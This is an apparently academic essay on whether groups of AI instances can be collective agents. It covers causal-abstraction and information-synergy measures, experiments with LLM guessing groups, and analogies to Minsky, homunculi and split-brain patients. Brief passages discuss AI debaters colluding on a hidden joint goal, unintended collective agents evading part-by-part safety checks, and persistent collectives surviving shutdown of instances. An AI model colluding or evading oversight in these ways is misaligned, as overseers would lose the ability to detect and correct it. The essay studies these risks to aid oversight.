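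Adding also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another. Ten unconnected instances that have run for years without supervision might score 0 on integration, 5 on autonomy and 5 on persistence, if we read the last two off the individual members. With equal weights, their total of 10 beats A, B and C, although they aren't a collective. Multiplying the scores avoids this, since a zero on integration makes the result zero. A then gets 4, while B and C tie at 12. Chan and colleagues may have had something similar in mind when they wrote that their characteristics increase agency particularly in combination, though they gave no formula. Someone who holds a threshold view could instead require a minimum of integration. B, which scores highest of the three under equal weights, might then fall short and not count as a group agent.

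The phrase "more of an agent" is clear only when one collective scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise it is no more definite than "better at tennis". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores for real systems include both kinds of case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores at least as high as AlphaGo on all four dimensions, but it scores lower than the Waymo car on autonomy and efficacy and higher on generality.

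This is awkward for the claim that the ten instances have more agency at stage 4 than at stage 3. They are more integrated at stage 4 and their goals last longer, but they have arguably lost some autonomy, because they now follow a plan they cannot alter instead of agreeing among themselves how to divide the work. A defender of the degree view can say that the gains outweigh the loss, but would need to explain why. Stage 5 doesn't raise this problem, since the ten score higher there than at stage 3 on all three dimensions.

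### Does a profile need a total?

Arguably, nobody needs a total across the dimensions, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each one to a different safeguard. Highly autonomous systems may need continuous monitoring, and effective ones need stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want, and a very general system may need rules that apply across several sectors.

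The same is true of collectives. Their scores on separate dimensions give an engineer information that a total of 6 or 8 would not. Because A is highly integrated, testing its members separately could miss what they do together. Because B is highly autonomous, someone must be able to intervene without waiting for a request from the network, and because B is persistent, shutting down the current instances may not end its projects.

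I think this reply is largely right about supervision, and it also explains when a total is legitimate.

Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* on a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and look at the capacities that matter for the question at hand. Dominic Martin, an ethicist, similarly recommended starting from the normative question, such as who is responsible. We can then weight the dimensions of agency according to the question. Integration should count heavily if we want to know which collective most needs testing as a whole, which puts A first, but B comes first if we want to know which is most likely to be pursuing its own projects next year.

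Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score is a total of this kind. It combines how much control a system has with how consequential its environment is, so complete control over a simulation scores 3, the same as intermediate control over an environment that the system affects through people. The score is meant to estimate risk, and they accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

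A profile alone doesn't answer yes-or-no questions, however, such as whether a promise bound the ten instances as a group. For those, we also need a rule for combining the dimensions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, uses a vague one to decide what to include. It covers systems that have a combination of Chan and colleagues' four properties "to some significant degree".

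Critics of this approach will also object that we can fill in a profile for something that isn't an agent. According to Facal, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, who defends an enactive account, suggests that current AI may be intelligence without agency. The difficulty remains for B even if we reject his account, because B's scores of 1, 4 and 3 might describe either a loosely integrated group agent or several independent agents that occasionally read one another's posts.

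## Can the degree of group agency be measured?

Scores like collective B's depend on judgment, but two recent methods use a calculation instead. One tests how well we can predict a group's behavior by treating it as a single decision-maker. The other looks for information about the group's future that is present in the whole group but in none of its members.

### Predicting a group as one decision-maker

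Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start from an idea close to Dennett's. They count a group as a collective agent when a model in which it rationally pursues a goal successfully predicts what its members jointly do. They worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent that nobody intended, with goals that none of them has alone.

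Their basic tool is the causal game, a diagram of a situation in which agents make decisions. Its nodes represent decisions, chance events and what each agent gains, and its arrows represent causal influence. Each node has a rule that produces its value. For a decision, this rule is the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do given each thing it might observe. An engineer can change the rules, for instance by making a test reward speed instead of accuracy, and see which policies change in response.

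A decision-maker is an agent with a certain goal if its policy is a rational response to every such change. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean "best response", the policy that best serves the goal while everything else stays fixed. Even a rock meets this condition if we suppose it values all outcomes equally, because then no policy is better than any other. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would adopt different policies in at least two situations.

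To apply this to groups, they compare two models. The detailed model has a decision for each member, and the simple one has a single decision-maker in place of the group. A translation specifies what each change to the members amounts to at the level of the group. For example, raising every salesperson's commission might amount to making the company care more about revenue. We can then predict the effect of a change either by working out what the members will do and translating the result, or by translating the change first and using the simple model. If the two predictions always agree, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, and if its single decision-maker is an agent, the group is a collective agent.

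### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems that learn by trial and error have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither tries to get the reward itself.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 20% of the time and action 2 leads to it 70% of the time. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. Action 1 then earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 on average, and action 2 earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. An accurate critic predicts these averages, so the actor takes action 2. If an engineer swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the averages become 0.74 and 0.34. Once the critic's predictions match the new averages, the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that wanted the reward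 would also have taken action 2 before the swap and action 1 after it.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the single-agent model in 2023, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a valid abstraction of the two-part model. Their result explains how a safety check on the separate parts can miss an incentive of the pair. An existing test for whether an agent has an incentive to influence something in its environment suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state. The pair does have one, since it gets more reward in one state than in the other, and the single-agent model explains why.

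### When members do not add up to an agent

Members can share a goal without forming an agent. Suppose two instances must each choose between an old and a new file format, and each wants the highest joint score. They score 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both currently use the old format, either one switching alone would lower the score from 1 to 0, so they may stay with it. A single agent in charge of both would switch them to the new format, so the one-agent model wrongly predicts that they will switch.

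If each instance instead expects the other to adapt to whatever it chooses, both pick the new format, and the one-agent model is right. Whether two instances form a collective agent thus depends on how they reason as well as on what they want. This could matter for AI collectives, because copies of one model may have unusually good grounds for predicting one another.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no change elsewhere would alter any member's policy, and the simple model distinguishes all the situations that the members can distinguish, then the group is at most a trivial agent in that model.

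The second condition is necessary because a coarse model can make fixed policies look flexible. For example, delivery robots might always drive slowly on ice and fast on dry roads. If a model records only that they are on a road, they seem to change their policy when they slow down in winter. A model that also records whether there is ice would show that their policy is the same all year.

One suggested use is in AI debate, a safety technique in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The technique could fail if the debaters colluded. A proof that they don't form a collective agent would give some assurance that they aren't pursuing a hidden joint goal. Jørgensen and colleagues have so far tried their framework only on mathematical examples and a simulation, so applying it to language models remains a proposal.

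### A thousand voters in five countries

The simulation was meant to show how much collective agency different voting rules produce. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each vote on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, and they differ in how much they care about each. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute once everyone had adjusted to everyone else.

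The simple model has five decision-makers instead of 1,000, and its formula for a country's interests has the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes to citizens translate into changes to countries, then tested it on 500 new changes. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its level from before anyone's preferences changed.

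They tried three voting rules. Under VCG voting (after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves), the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, and payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. Each error below is a total over the five countries.

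| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The one-agent model is exact for VCG voting, because the sum of the citizens' formulas is a formula of the same form. The 5% missing from the VCG country's 95.0% is therefore error in the trained translation, and doesn't mean the country is only 95% of an agent. Some of the median country's shortfall may also be translation error, so the gap between 95.0% and 88.6% is weak evidence that the VCG country is more of an agent.

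The random dictator's score is low because nobody can predict who will win the draw. If the same citizen decided every time, the country would follow that citizen's formula exactly, and the method should score it as highly as a VCG country. Pettit would call such a country a front for its dictator. So the method measures whether a group behaves as if it had one stable goal, but not whether that goal belongs to the group or to one of its members.

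### Information that only the whole carries

The second method doesn't mention goals. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is one bit if the first thing settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question about the second, and zero if it doesn't help at all. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the following formula, the "practical criterion", to groups of AI agents:

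S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Xₖ,ₜ is what member k does at time t, Vₜ is some feature of the whole group at that time, and I is mutual information. The first term measures how well this feature predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each member's behaviour predicts that value. A positive score indicates synergy, meaning information that we can get from the members together but not from any one of them alone.

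Suppose two instances each pick red or blue every minute. Each instance's picks look like coin flips, but the two instances alternate between matching and differing. Whether they match now determines whether they will match in the next minute, which gives one bit of information. Neither pick alone helps predict whether they will match next, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

Now suppose both pick red one minute and blue the next. The group's colour predicts its next colour, but so does each instance's pick, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With ten instances in step it would be 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, explain that the formula subtracts shared information once for every member who has it, so large groups can score below zero even when they have synergy. Their first correction adds the shared bit back nine times,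 which raises −9 to 0, the right score for ten instances in step because they have no synergy.

The formula only needs a record of what happened, which is its main practical advantage over the causal method but also a weakness. *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which developed the underlying theory, interprets causation in such records as the ability to predict. But prediction doesn't tell us where a pattern comes from. Someone outside could send the two instances their colours each minute, arranged so that they alternately match and differ. The score would still be 1, even though the instances never affect each other. We could find this out only by intervening, for example by changing one instance's colour.

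### Ten agents guess a number

In Riedl's experiment, ten agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents who think alike. If the target is 247 and all ten agents guess 24, the total is 240, which is too low. If they all then guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high, and the group can alternate between the two indefinitely. To win, seven agents have to guess 25 while three guess 24, so they need different roles without being able to agree on them.

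Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gives each agent a short biography, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin. The third prompt adds an instruction to the biographies to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. In the formula, each X is an agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, and V is the group's total error.

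Short games can produce patterns by accident, so Riedl compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another reorders blocks of rounds, which disrupts how agents respond to one another over time. A group passes if its real record scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups passed at the usual 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. A test that combines all the groups gives much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, although a few extreme groups can strongly influence such a test. Riedl also subtracted the typical score of the shuffled records from each score, and the corrected scores tend to be above zero with every prompt. The method can therefore suggest that groups of this sort tend to have synergy, but it can rarely establish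 that a particular group has it.

The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. Riedl sorts each quantity into just "high" and "low", so the first term of the formula is at most one bit. The highest corrected score is about 4.9, which is possible only if the shuffled records scored about −3.9 or lower. A positive corrected score shows that a group's records differ from their shuffled versions, but the theory's guarantee of emergence applies to scores that are positive before the correction.

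The prompts made no significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups won, but they did affect how the groups worked. With the first two prompts, the guesses of any three agents barely helped predict the group's next error. With the third they clearly predicted it, and Riedl concludes that this prompt turns a collection of individuals into a collective. Yet the third prompt produced the weakest evidence on the practical criterion (p = 0.02, against 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain prompt). Riedl argues that agents who think about the others all align with the same group signal, which makes the group stable but also makes its members' information overlap, and the formula penalises overlap. Synergy and overlap predicted success only together.

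Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each model and prompt.

| Model | Wins, plain | Wins, persona | Wins, third prompt | Pooled p-value, practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.00024 |

The smallest model mostly got stuck alternating between too high and too low. Gemini's groups won most often. The pooled test showed no synergy in them, but a different test on the corrected scores did with the persona prompt and the third prompt. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, got caught in loops as it tried to reconcile its own search with the others' unseen guesses, so Riedl had to add a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

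### Two verdicts on one group

Jørgensen and colleagues' test cases are countries and Riedl's are guessing groups, but we can work out what result each method would give for the same group.

The one-agent model would fit most of the guessing groups poorly. A single agent controlling all ten guesses could choose any total from 0 to 500 and find the target by repeated halving within nine rounds. Only about 23% of the GPT-4.1 groups finished before round ten, yet the synergy scores are above zero on average. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for agents that are only approximately rational, so a slow group could be described as an error-prone agent with the same goal. But the more error we allow, the more groups will fit the model.

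At stage 4 of the five-stage example, the disagreement could go the other way. Suppose the ten instances follow their stored plan so faithfully that they all take the same position on every question. If we change the plan, all their positions change with it, and a model with one decision-maker predicts them very well. Their synergy is zero, because we can learn as much from any one of them as from all ten.

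More worryingly, both methods can give a positive result at stage 1, where the ten work for different users and have no contact. If each instance does the best it can for its own user, the ten together do exactly what a single agent would do if its goal were the sum of the ten users' goals, and they respond to every change as that agent would. The one-agent model is exact, so the ten satisfy the definition of a collective agent. Defenders can reply that this model is no simpler than ten separate ones, so we gain nothing by treating the ten as one. That seems right, but the definition doesn't require simplicity, and adding that requirement would mean deciding how much simpler the one-agent model must be.

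The synergy formula has a similar problem. Suppose two unconnected instances each post 0 or 1, keep the same number for a long time, and occasionally switch at random. If V is the total of the two numbers, V gives about 1.5 bits of information about its own next value, and each instance's number gives about 0.5. Subtracting the two 0.5s from 1.5 leaves a score of about 0.5, even though the instances are unconnected. The synergy comes from adding the numbers, since knowing the total requires both. Riedl's group error is also a total, so comparisons with agents that search independently are more informative than the raw score. Riedl includes such a comparison, and the scores stay above zero on average.

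### Frames of reference

Both methods require choices before any measurement. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They use an account of agency by Barandiaran and others, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They hold that we can apply each condition only relative to a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

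We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and its behaviour would be consistent with this. To rule this out, we need a principle about which goals are meaningful, and we can't get one from the thermostat itself.

The choice of boundary matters for the ten instances at stage 4. If the boundary includes only the running instances, their goals come from a file outside the group. If it also includes the plan and the memory, the goals are internal. If it includes the person who wrote the plan, the group can revise its aims after all, because one of its members can.

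A similar question arises about whether language models adapt, since their weights normally stay fixed during a task. If a policy is a rule that takes everything an instance has read and gives its next output, the policy never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues' result then rules out a non-trivial collective agent, provided the simple model keeps all the details of what the instances read. If we say instead that an instance adopts a new policy when it reads that a deadline has moved, the result doesn't apply, even though the instances behave the same way under both descriptions.

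Results from the information-theoretic method also depend on the analyst's choices. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which feature of the whole to predict, over what timescale, or how to measure shared information. They recommend giving theoretical reasons for these choices and checking that the results hold under other choices. Some of Riedl's results don't hold. A second test, which looks for synergy between pairs of agents, finds it with the first two prompts but not the third when Riedl sorts guesses into three levels and removes simple trends over time. When Riedl instead subtracts the behaviour of independent searchers, the test finds synergy only with the third prompt.

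Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't require this. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet a train has an exact speed relative to the ground, and we usually have good reasons to measure it that way. Some frames for agency may likewise be better than others because they let us predict more, which Abel and colleagues mention as one possible principle for choosing. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He could add that measures of agency can disagree without casting doubt on agency, just as thermometers can disagree without casting doubt on temperature. But we know a lot about why thermometers go wrong, and there is no comparable theory of error for measures of group agency.

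### Where a cut-off would come from

Zero looks like a natural cut-off for both methods, but on the causal method it depends on the baseline. A group scores zero on that method when treating it as an agent predicts no better than assuming that nothing changes. If the baseline also allowed for the average change in citizens' preferences, it would predict better, and some countries that now score above zero would drop below it.

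A series of countries whose scores approach zero gradually is also easy to build. Suppose a country uses median voting, except that a lottery before each vote sometimes selects a random citizen to decide instead. As the probability of this rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the score should fall from about 88.6% to about −9.3%, with no sudden drop where the country stops being an agent.

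Jørgensen and colleagues' definition has a sharp line if we require the one-agent model to be exact. VCG countries meet that requirement, but hardly any real group would, because real groups don't follow formulas perfectly. For groups that fit the model only approximately, the researchers say that the right notion of approximation depends on the context.

A score above zero on the synergy formula is enough to show emergence, but emergence isn't agency. Sas and colleagues detect emergence in simulated flocks whose members steer towards the centre, avoid collisions and align with their neighbours, and few people would say that such a flock has beliefs and goals. Riedl likewise warns against reading sophisticated cognition into synergy, which also occurs in simple processes of contagion. The 5% level in the shuffling tests is no better as a cut-off for agency, since it limits the rate of false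 positives, and even a tiny amount of synergy would pass given a long enough record.

An engineer could set a cut-off according to what the measurement is for. The median-voting country counts as an agent if the one-agent model has to remove 80% of the baseline error to be useful for planning, but not if an insurer needs it to remove 90%.

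## Are individual agents already collectives?

Anyone who sets a cut-off for group agency has clear cases of single agents in mind, such as a person or one running instance of a model. Several theories of mind hold that these clear cases consist of many simpler agents. If so, having agents as members is no reason to deny that a group is also an agent.

### Minsky's tower builder

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky set out the best-known theory of this kind in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *The World of Blocks*, he imagines a child making a tower. A mental agent called Builder is in control, but making a tower is too complicated for one simple agent, so Builder relies on Add, which puts a single block on top. Add in turn relies on See, Move and Find. See has to recognise blocks in any light, Move has to guide the hand without knocking the tower over, and Find must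 not choose a block already holding the tower up.

Minsky's rule is to check at every step that none of the agents is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. From the outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but it contains only switches that turn one another on and off, and the knowledge lies in how they are connected.

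Minsky describes the child as a society of "agents", but most of these are not agents on List and Pettit's definition. A switch, for example, has no representation of the world and no goal.

These parts can still conflict. In *The Society of Mind*, a set of MIT course slides, Muco (2015) quotes Minsky's principle of noncompromise, that the longer an agent's subordinates conflict, the more ground the agent loses to its rivals. If the child's urges to build the tower and to knock it down stay deadlocked, hunger may win, and the child goes to look for a biscuit. The ten instances at stage 5 settle disputes by voting, but Minsky's principle suggests that a system can resolve conflicts without a vote or a boss.

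### Clever wholes, stupider parts

Homuncular functionalism is the view that we can explain a mind by positing smaller agents inside it, called homunculi, as long as each is less clever than the whole it helps to explain. The condition matters because if we explained sight by saying that a little man in the head watches the images the eyes send, we would still have to explain how he sees.

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) recalls the view he defended in 1978. It replaces the little man in the brain with a committee whose members each have a narrower task, then replaces each member with a committee of still less clever ones. Eventually the tasks are simple enough for a machine to do, such as picking the larger of two numbers.

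*An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities* (Johnson, 2009) describes an imaginary face recogniser that the philosopher William Lycan used to illustrate the view. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in profile, an analyser encodes its features, a "librarian" compares the code with stored ones, and a "public relations officer" passes the matching name to a speech routine. The analyser consists of a projector that lays a grid over the face and a scanner that records each square as 0 or 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which depends on chemicals that react to light. The face recogniser clearly has a purpose and the chemicals hardly have one, but Lycan thinks purpose comes in degrees, so we needn't find the step at which it disappears.

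Johnson objects that Lycan treats descriptions as if they were things. Cells are made of molecules, but a carrier of hereditary information just is a stretch of DNA, described by what it does. Similarly, "the librarian" may only be a description of what certain neurons do. If Johnson is right, a person isn't a group of homunculi. The ten instances, by contrast, are separate running programs that an engineer can pause one at a time.

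### Patients with divided brains

The two halves of a brain are more straightforwardly separate. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the hemispheres. What a person sees to the left of centre goes first to the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand. What they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere, which mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

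*Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (Nagel 1971) describes experiments in which researchers flashed words on one or both sides of split-brain patients' visual field. When "hat" appeared on the left, the patient's left hand could pick out a hat from among hidden objects, while the patient insisted they had seen nothing. When "pencil" appeared on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, each hand searched for its own object and discarded the other's.

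In one case, a patient held a pipe out of sight in the left hand and had to write down what it was. The hand laboriously wrote "PI", then sped up, turned the I into an E and finished the word "PENCIL". The left hemisphere had presumably guessed from the first letters and interfered. The hand then crossed out the ending and drew a pipe.

Nagel thinks the right hemisphere does too much to be a bundle of reflexes, since it understands instructions and finds the right object. But it is also hard to believe that each split-brain patient has two minds, because outside the laboratory they behave like one person. It seems arbitrary to say that a second mind exists only during experiments, since the brain's anatomy doesn't change when an experiment starts. Nagel concludes that no whole number of minds fits these patients. He adds that ordinary people also have two hemispheres that exchange information,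 only more effectively, so our own unity may be a matter of how well the parts are integrated.

In later experiments, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017, *Split brain*) confirmed that two patients could not compare things on the left with things on the right. Yet both patients were fully aware of stimuli anywhere in the visual field, and could respond with either hand or in words. The Oxford University Press blog (2017) summarised the patients as single conscious agents whose two streams of perception remain separate.

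Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the results don't require a single controller, because one hemisphere may pick up on cues that the other produces. The experimenters themselves raised another possibility, reported in Discover magazine, that the patients' brains had found new ways to reconnect in the decades since their operations. With only two patients, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

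According to *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain*, the philosophers Tim Bayne, David Chalmers and others hold that split-brain patients' consciousness is phenomenally unified but access-disunified. Roughly, all their experiences belong to one overall experience, but the patients can't use them all together when they reason or speak.

If Volz and Gazzaniga are right that a split-brain patient's hemispheres coordinate by cues, the hemispheres resemble two AI instances that never exchange messages but notice the changes each makes to the same program. On List and Pettit's conditions, the patient could still be one agent if the cues make the whole person's behaviour flexible enough.

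### From persons to groups

On these views, a person has parts that are agents and is still one agent. So the fact that ten instances are agents doesn't by itself prevent them from forming another agent together.

Pruss (2010) makes a bolder claim, suggesting that any adequate naturalist account of human consciousness will probably count many social groups as conscious persons too. His reason is that groups represent their surroundings and themselves, and respond in sophisticated ways. The argument about agency doesn't depend on groups being conscious.

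The argument removes one objection to group agency, that there can't be agents inside agents, but gives no reason to think that a particular group is an agent. A crowd leaving a stadium has agents as members, and so does a company. At stage 4, we still have to ask whether the shared plan and memory are enough to make the group an agent.

Some definitions of a person rule out persons within persons. The philosopher David Lewis defined a person as a series of mentally connected stages that isn't part of any larger series of that kind. *Homunculi Are People Too!* offers a counterexample, a person who is part of a much larger person with a separate mental life, and proposes a small repair to the definition. The exclusion therefore seems to be an accident of wording that we can remove while keeping the rest of Lewis's account.

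### Agents by courtesy

The most obvious reply is that a person's parts aren't really agents. Minsky rules out intelligent parts, and Dennett has said that when we describe a part of the brain as deciding or remembering, we ascribe only a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of that capacity to it. If the parts are agents only in this weak sense, the human case doesn't show that full agents can combine into another agent.

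The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it is a fallacy to apply psychological words to parts of an animal, because those words make sense only for the whole animal (Balderas Rosas 2014, *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*).

Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, argues that there is no general rule against wholes and parts sharing a capacity. For example, planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning in which a system predicts what will happen next, and suggested it might describe groups of neurons as well as whole animals. Later researchers used it to simulate real neural activity. Figdor sees no good reason to say that the neurons predict only in a weaker sense.

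Figdor's examples answer Bennett and Hacker better than they answer the courtesy reply. Even if some neurons literally predict, prediction is only part of what List and Pettit require for agency. The examples show that a full agent could contain other full agents, but not that a person does.

Dennett's 2008 essay treats the parts as somewhat closer to agents. He now thinks he stopped dividing the mind into simpler homunculi at least one step too early, because neurons are living cells that compete for energy and raw materials. He contrasts them with computer circuits, which all get the power they need and so have nothing to compete for. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that a later version of this revision may matter more than Dennett recognised. Still, a cell that competes for energy may not represent anything, so neurons may fall short of agency too.

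*Desire homuncularism* reverses the original objection, arguing that a system can genuinely care about something only if its parts do. On this view, a group could have real goals only if its members were agents of a sort. Human groups would then be better candidates for having real goals than AI collectives, unless the AI instances themselves care about something.

The split-brain cases are the best evidence against the courtesy reply. People can survive the removal of one hemisphere and remain agents, so one hemisphere seems to be enough for agency. But it doesn't follow that each hemisphere is an agent while the two are connected. Each half of a cut flatworm can grow into a complete worm, yet an uncut flatworm isn't two worms. Split-brain patients show that a person can come close to containing two agents, but it is much less clear whether ordinary people do.

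### Brains and message boards

Another reply is that brains do contain agents but are far more integrated than groups. The hemispheres constantly exchange signals through millions of fibres, whereas ten AI instances exchange a few pages of text. A group might therefore be too loosely connected for the comparison with a person to help.

Split-brain patients weaken this reply, because they can still work and run their lives without the main connection between the hemispheres. But they keep other connections deep in the brain, and their hemispheres share one body and one past, so they are still much closer to an ordinary person than to ten programs on a message board.

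The amount of communication between parts is a poor guide to how integrated they are, since a single word such as "stop" can change what all ten instances do. Neurons and instances differ more clearly in what happens when they are removed. Most neurons die, whereas an engineer can move an instance to another user's task the same day. An instance is therefore more independent than a neuron, though not obviously more independent than an employee.

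If brains differ from groups in how integrated they are, a sufficiently integrated group could be an agent for the same reason a person is. The integration reply therefore gives us reason to doubt only that loose collectives are agents, such as the open network of travel, airline and bank agents.

### Two levels that shape each other

Minsky, Dennett and Lycan explain the whole by its parts, but the whole can also change its parts. A company may want its staff to be more loyal and train them accordingly. At stage 5, the ten instances might vote to rewrite the instructions that each of them follows. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with Claude about agents made up of other agents, Jan Kulveit argues that we lack a good mathematical theory of such cases.

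Kulveit wants a theory that treats parts and wholes as the same kind of object. A theory in which individuals vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory he wants must also represent aims and beliefs, and be able to describe conflict between levels, or a whole that gains agency at its members' expense. Game theory treats the levels differently, because it distinguishes players from coalitions and games. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism suits actions better than beliefs or goals. Kulveit finds active inference more promising, because it describes everything in terms of roughly one thing, belief, and lets the levels influence each other. He still considers the problem unsolved.

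Jørgensen and colleagues' causal method meets some of these demands, since it places decision-makers with goals at both levels, as in the actor-critic example. But it translates only from members to group, and its two models describe the same behaviour in different levels of detail. It therefore has no obvious way to represent a company that wants to change its employees' goals.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay sketched a toy model in which agency at one level doesn't guarantee agency at the other. In this model, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both flip. Each player's choice can show intent, because flipping is best for a player who wants to match the other but expects the other to counter any fixed choice.

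If we treat the pair as one chooser, flipping both coins gives it the average of the values it places on the four possible results. If those values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, the average is 1.25, and the pair would do better to pick the result worth 3 directly. If all four values are equal, flipping is only as good as picking any result directly. So flipping is never the single best choice for the pair, and the pair shows no collective intent.

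If both players instead choose heads, the pair does count as having intent under the model, because the pair might value two heads most. This makes the model a weak test for group agents, since two strangers in different cities who both happened to choose heads would also pass. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic, and it was never meant to replace evidence about how the members interact.

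Kulveit hopes that a proper theory would also apply within a single AI system. Training might produce parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. The system might then resolve conflicts between these parts by suppressing some of them or by finding a compromise that suits them all.

### Several viewpoints in one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for multiple viewpoints in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to non-reasoning models, including a counterpart of each. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify conversational behaviour, such as questions followed by answers, and to estimate how many viewpoints each text contained.

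Kim and colleagues compared texts from DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, adjusting for length and for the problem. Questions followed by answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's texts, and shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, the judge found five viewpoints, including a critic who rechecked assumptions. When the task was to rewrite a sentence, the judge found seven viewpoints in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

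To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a 0.86 correlation with the true numbers, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

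They also changed the internal activity of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They identified a feature that becomes active with words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Accuracy over 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening the feature instead reduced accuracy to 23.8%, and strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

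In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself, although the training rewarded neither behavior. By step 120, the judge found two personas that referred to themselves as "we". The model reconciled opposing views hardly more often than before, so the approaches seem to have competed more than they combined.

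Copies first trained on written dialogues also improved faster than copies first trained on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy at step 40 compared with 28%. These experiments make it likely that dialogue helps models reason. They don't show that the voices are agents, since surprise and self-questioning could prompt a model to check its work. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

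There is good reason to doubt that the voices are separate agents. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, so no voice can have information that the others lack, whereas each split-brain hemisphere does. A voice is more like one side of an argument that a person has with herself, and it has no memory or aims that outlast the text.

### One transcript, ten roles

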